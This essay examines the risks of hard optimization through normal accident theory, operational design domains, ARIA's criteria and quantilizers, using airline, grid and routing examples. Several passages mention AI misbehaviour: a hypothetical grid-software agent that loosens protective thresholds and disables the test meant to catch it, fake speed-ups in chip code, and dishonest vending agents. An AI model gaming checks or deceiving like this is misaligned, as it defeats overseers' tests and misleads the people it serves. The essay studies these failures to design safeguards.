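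### Perrow's two dimensions

*Normal Accidents*, written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, is perhaps the best-known attempt to sort dangerous systems from safe ones. In it, the sociologist Charles Perrow classified technologies by interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways operators don't expect or can't see. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly affects others. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, and that society shouldn't build such systems if the accidents would be extremely serious.

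Hard optimization tightens coupling because it removes slack. When an airline cuts the slack in its turnarounds from 20 minutes to five, the flights are the same but each delay spreads much further. The power grid is tightly coupled whatever the schedule. A disturbance in Atlanta can appear in frequency measurements in Albany, some 1,300 km away (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018).

Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, defines its concepts badly and offers little help with policy. The 2003 blackout supports the first point. The grid fits Perrow's description, but the investigation found overgrown trees and failed alarms, and operators could have acted in time if they had known.

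*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that Perrow's theory identifies real risks but is too pessimistic. Perrow considered only one way to make a system safer, adding redundant parts, which does increase complexity. Engineers can also remove a hazard or loosen the coupling. For example, air traffic controllers work in separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart that a mistake can be corrected. Engineers also don't have to foresee every cause of an accident, since lifeboats help whatever causes a ship to sink. This reply is convincing, and it suggests asking how easily an operator can add slack, as well as how tightly coupled the system already is.

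Perrow's scheme also leaves out strategic behaviour. California's electricity auction had no accident of the kind Perrow described, because nothing malfunctioned, but electricity buyers still lost tens of millions of dollars.

### Operating limits for vehicles and for ARIA's demonstrations

The automated vehicle industry defines a driving system's operational design domain as the conditions it is specifically designed for, including restrictions on place, weather and time of day (BSI, *Operational design domain (ODD)*, 2023). University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* says that developers must show that the vehicle is safe within those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control to a driver.

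International rules now include these ideas. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, says manufacturers would have to describe geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other road users. The draft set no numerical performance requirements and relied instead on a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and on monitoring after deployment.

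An airline could write a similar domain for its roster solver, for example that current rest rules apply, at most 2% of crews are absent and no more than one base is closed. Southwest was outside any such domain once a storm closed most of its operation at two bases in December 2022. The closest it had to a safe state was cancelling two-thirds of its flights, and it decided to do that on 26 December, two days after crew scheduling had become the main problem. In Ohio the operators didn't know they had left the secure range, because the alarms had stalled. A stated domain is a useful addition to the three features because neither size nor speed describes this failure to detect a change in conditions.

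Stating a domain doesn't ensure that the system stays in it. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) criticizes the industry definition for not specifying how the conditions a vehicle is designed for relate to those in which people use it.

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for ARIA listed criteria for early demonstrations of its gatekeeper approach. An application should be "known in principle", meaning that the problem is scientifically well understood and not seriously difficult to measure, so the difficulty comes from its many interacting parts. It should also be "predictable in principle", meaning that small differences at the start don't come to dominate the result. Finally, there should be an existing controller to compare against. Such a controller can also serve as a backup, as it did in the cooling trials.

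ARIA used these criteria to choose projects that might succeed within the programme, not to certify that a domain was safe. Delivery routing and power dispatch are both on its list. California's auction would probably have met both criteria, because it scheduled a well-understood physical system and neither criterion covers whether people gain from misleading the software. One aim of Ammann's 2026 thesis is to extend formal methods to less tidy systems, including those with random environments and learned components.

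### A quantilizer against a minimum number of spare crews

Suppose that 0.1% of an airline's past rosters would collapse if it used them again. A quantilizer with $q=1\%$ that used these rosters as its base distribution would pick at random from the cheapest 1% of them, and its guarantee is only that

$$P(\text{collapse})\le\frac{0.1\%}{1\%}=10\%.$$

The real probability may be far lower, but it would reach 10% if every roster that would collapse were among the cheapest 1%. That is plausible because having few spare crews makes a roster cheap. At 10% a month, the airline would have a 72% chance of at least one collapse a year, compared with about 1% if it drew from all its past rosters without ranking them.

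Even the 0.1% is hard to establish. At one roster a month, the airline would need about 250 years without a collapse before the rule of three gave a 95% upper bound of 0.1%. Twenty years without a collapse give an upper bound of 1.2%, and dividing that by the quantilizer's 1% gives more than 100%, which guarantees nothing. A new law can also void the guarantee overnight. If stricter rest rules meant that a third of the old rosters would now collapse, the base distribution could no longer be trusted.

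Now suppose that drawing a roster from the cheapest 1% costs £200,000 a month more than taking the cheapest one. That money would pay for ten more reserve crews at £20,000 each. An airline with 1,000 duties a day and a 1% absence rate runs short on about 3% of days if it has 16 reserves, but on fewer than one day in 100,000 if it has 26. The planner adds a constraint to the model requiring at least 26 reserves every day, and the solver then finds the cheapest roster that meets it.

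The constraint protects against the shortage that someone anticipated. It relies on absences being independent, so it wouldn't cover a rule change that removed 5% of the crews. But a planner can check it, and its protection doesn't shrink when the solver searches harder.

Demski and Garrabrant call $q$ a knob that seems to improve performance as a user turns it, but also raises the risk of a failure that may be sudden. An airline with a 10% monthly risk of failure still has a 28% chance of getting through its first year without one. After such a year, its managers might halve $q$ to save money, which would double the bound on the monthly risk to 20%.

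Other mild methods lack even the quantilizer's guarantee. A common one in machine learning penalizes straying from a trusted policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that when errors are heavy-tailed, the score can climb despite this penalty while the true value ends up no better than the trusted policy's. Carey adds that if such a method settles on a single action from a continuous range, its possible loss has no limit.

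### When nobody can name the missing constraint

Quantilizers are best suited to the kind of problem the UPS team had. The team's first routes broke unwritten rules that the drivers' own routes mostly obeyed. Choosing at random among the better routes that drivers had actually used would probably have avoided the worst mistakes, because of the drivers' knowledge rather than the randomness. UPS later captured some of this knowledge in limits based on delivery history, and kept optimizing hard within them.

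For an agent that maintains grid software, the case for randomizing is stronger because the hidden loss could be ruinous and the list of possible tricks is open-ended. Suppose that one in 100,000 sets of changes by human engineers would loosen the protective thresholds and also disable the test that should catch this. A hard optimizer that finds this combination may choose it every time, while a 0.01-quantilizer would choose it with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000 per set. At one set a day, that still allows up to a 31% chance of choosing it within a year.

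According to MIRI, another advantage of a quantilizer is that it won't delegate its job to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. This protection is weaker in 2026, because engineers often delegate their work to AI agents and a base distribution copied from them would include that habit.

Random choice also works against opponents. Suppose a market operator can audit only one of two power stations each day. A station that cheats gains $10,000 if it isn't audited and loses $15,000 if it is. If the operator always audits the same station, the other one cheats. If the operator tosses a coin to choose, cheating loses an average of $2,500, so neither station has a reason to cheat. *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction* (2020) studies a harder version, in which one side chooses which links of a network to block.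 A solver can calculate the best probabilities exactly, so this kind of randomization isn't mild optimization. *Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (2023) calculates them for setting prices when demand is uncertain.

For the failures in the earlier cases, the likely effect of choosing at random among good options is as follows.

| Failure | Would mild optimization have prevented it? | More direct remedy |
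|---|---|---|
| UPS's first routes | Probably, with drivers' own routes as the base | Limits based on delivery history |
| Interacting buckling modes | No, nearby shapes are about equally strong | A limit on combined buckling |
| Ohio blackout | No | Tree trimming and working alarms |
| Spanish blackout | Probably not | A minimum of reactive absorption |
| IndiGo cancellations | Not reliably, since past rosters followed the old rules | Minimum reserves under the new rules |
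| Just-in-time stoppages | No, managers chose low stock deliberately | Stock to cover the time-to-recover |
| California bidding | Slightly, by making schedules harder to predict | A corrected payment formula |
| German petrol margins | Perhaps, but sellers had no reason to use it | Regulation |
| Unsafe ACAS X advice | No, the timing estimate was poor | A better estimate and a monitor |
| Fake speed-ups in chip code | Partly | A repaired test |
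| Dishonest vending agents | Partly, with honest traders as the base | Enforced rules, or a different model |

Mild optimization helps most where people ordinarily respect something that the score omits. It helps little where the data are wrong, equipment fails, or all the good plans share the same weakness.

### Connected systems and delayed benefits

Critics can reply that all three features describe a system only at the time of measurement. Dalrymple told ARIA in 2025 that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires. Domains also affect each other without a network connection. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis gives the example of a lockdown that changes the demand for electricity. A company with 10 narrow programs has 45 possible pairwise connections, and one with 50 has 1,225. Each program may pass its own review while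 no one reviews the loop they form together. For instance, if a firm links its demand forecasts, prices and orders, the forecast affects the price, which changes the demand that the next forecast learns from.

This objection is serious because each connection usually saves money and looks small. It supports reassessing a program whenever the program gains a new kind of output, gets new information about its operators, or starts scoring results over a longer period. It gives much less reason to make the courier's current solver choose a slower route.

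Defenders of optimization can reply that such caution, applied from the start, would have blocked solvers that turned out to be useful, because no solver has a safety record before its first use. To show from experience alone that catastrophes happen less than once in 10,000 site-years, an operator needs about 30,000 catastrophe-free site-years, which it can't collect without deploying the software. Dulac and colleagues say that most high-risk systems would have to shut down if operators had to resolve all uncertainty first. But their example, the Space Shuttle, is awkward for this argument, because it flew with more than 3,000 safety waivers and two Shuttles were lost with their crews.

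Delaying a better optimizer can also do harm. PJM put the savings from integer programming at $60 million a year, so a ten-year delay would have cost about $600 million. Requiring flawless advice from ACAS X at every grid point would have kept TCAS in use, even though ACAS X was much safer in simulations.

The delay can be short where a firm can start small and undo mistakes. UPS, for example, began with 21 drivers. A grid operator can't as easily try a new protection setting on 21 customers, because a fault in one place can spread to the rest. It therefore has to learn more from simulation and rely more on safety margins that the optimizer can't use up.
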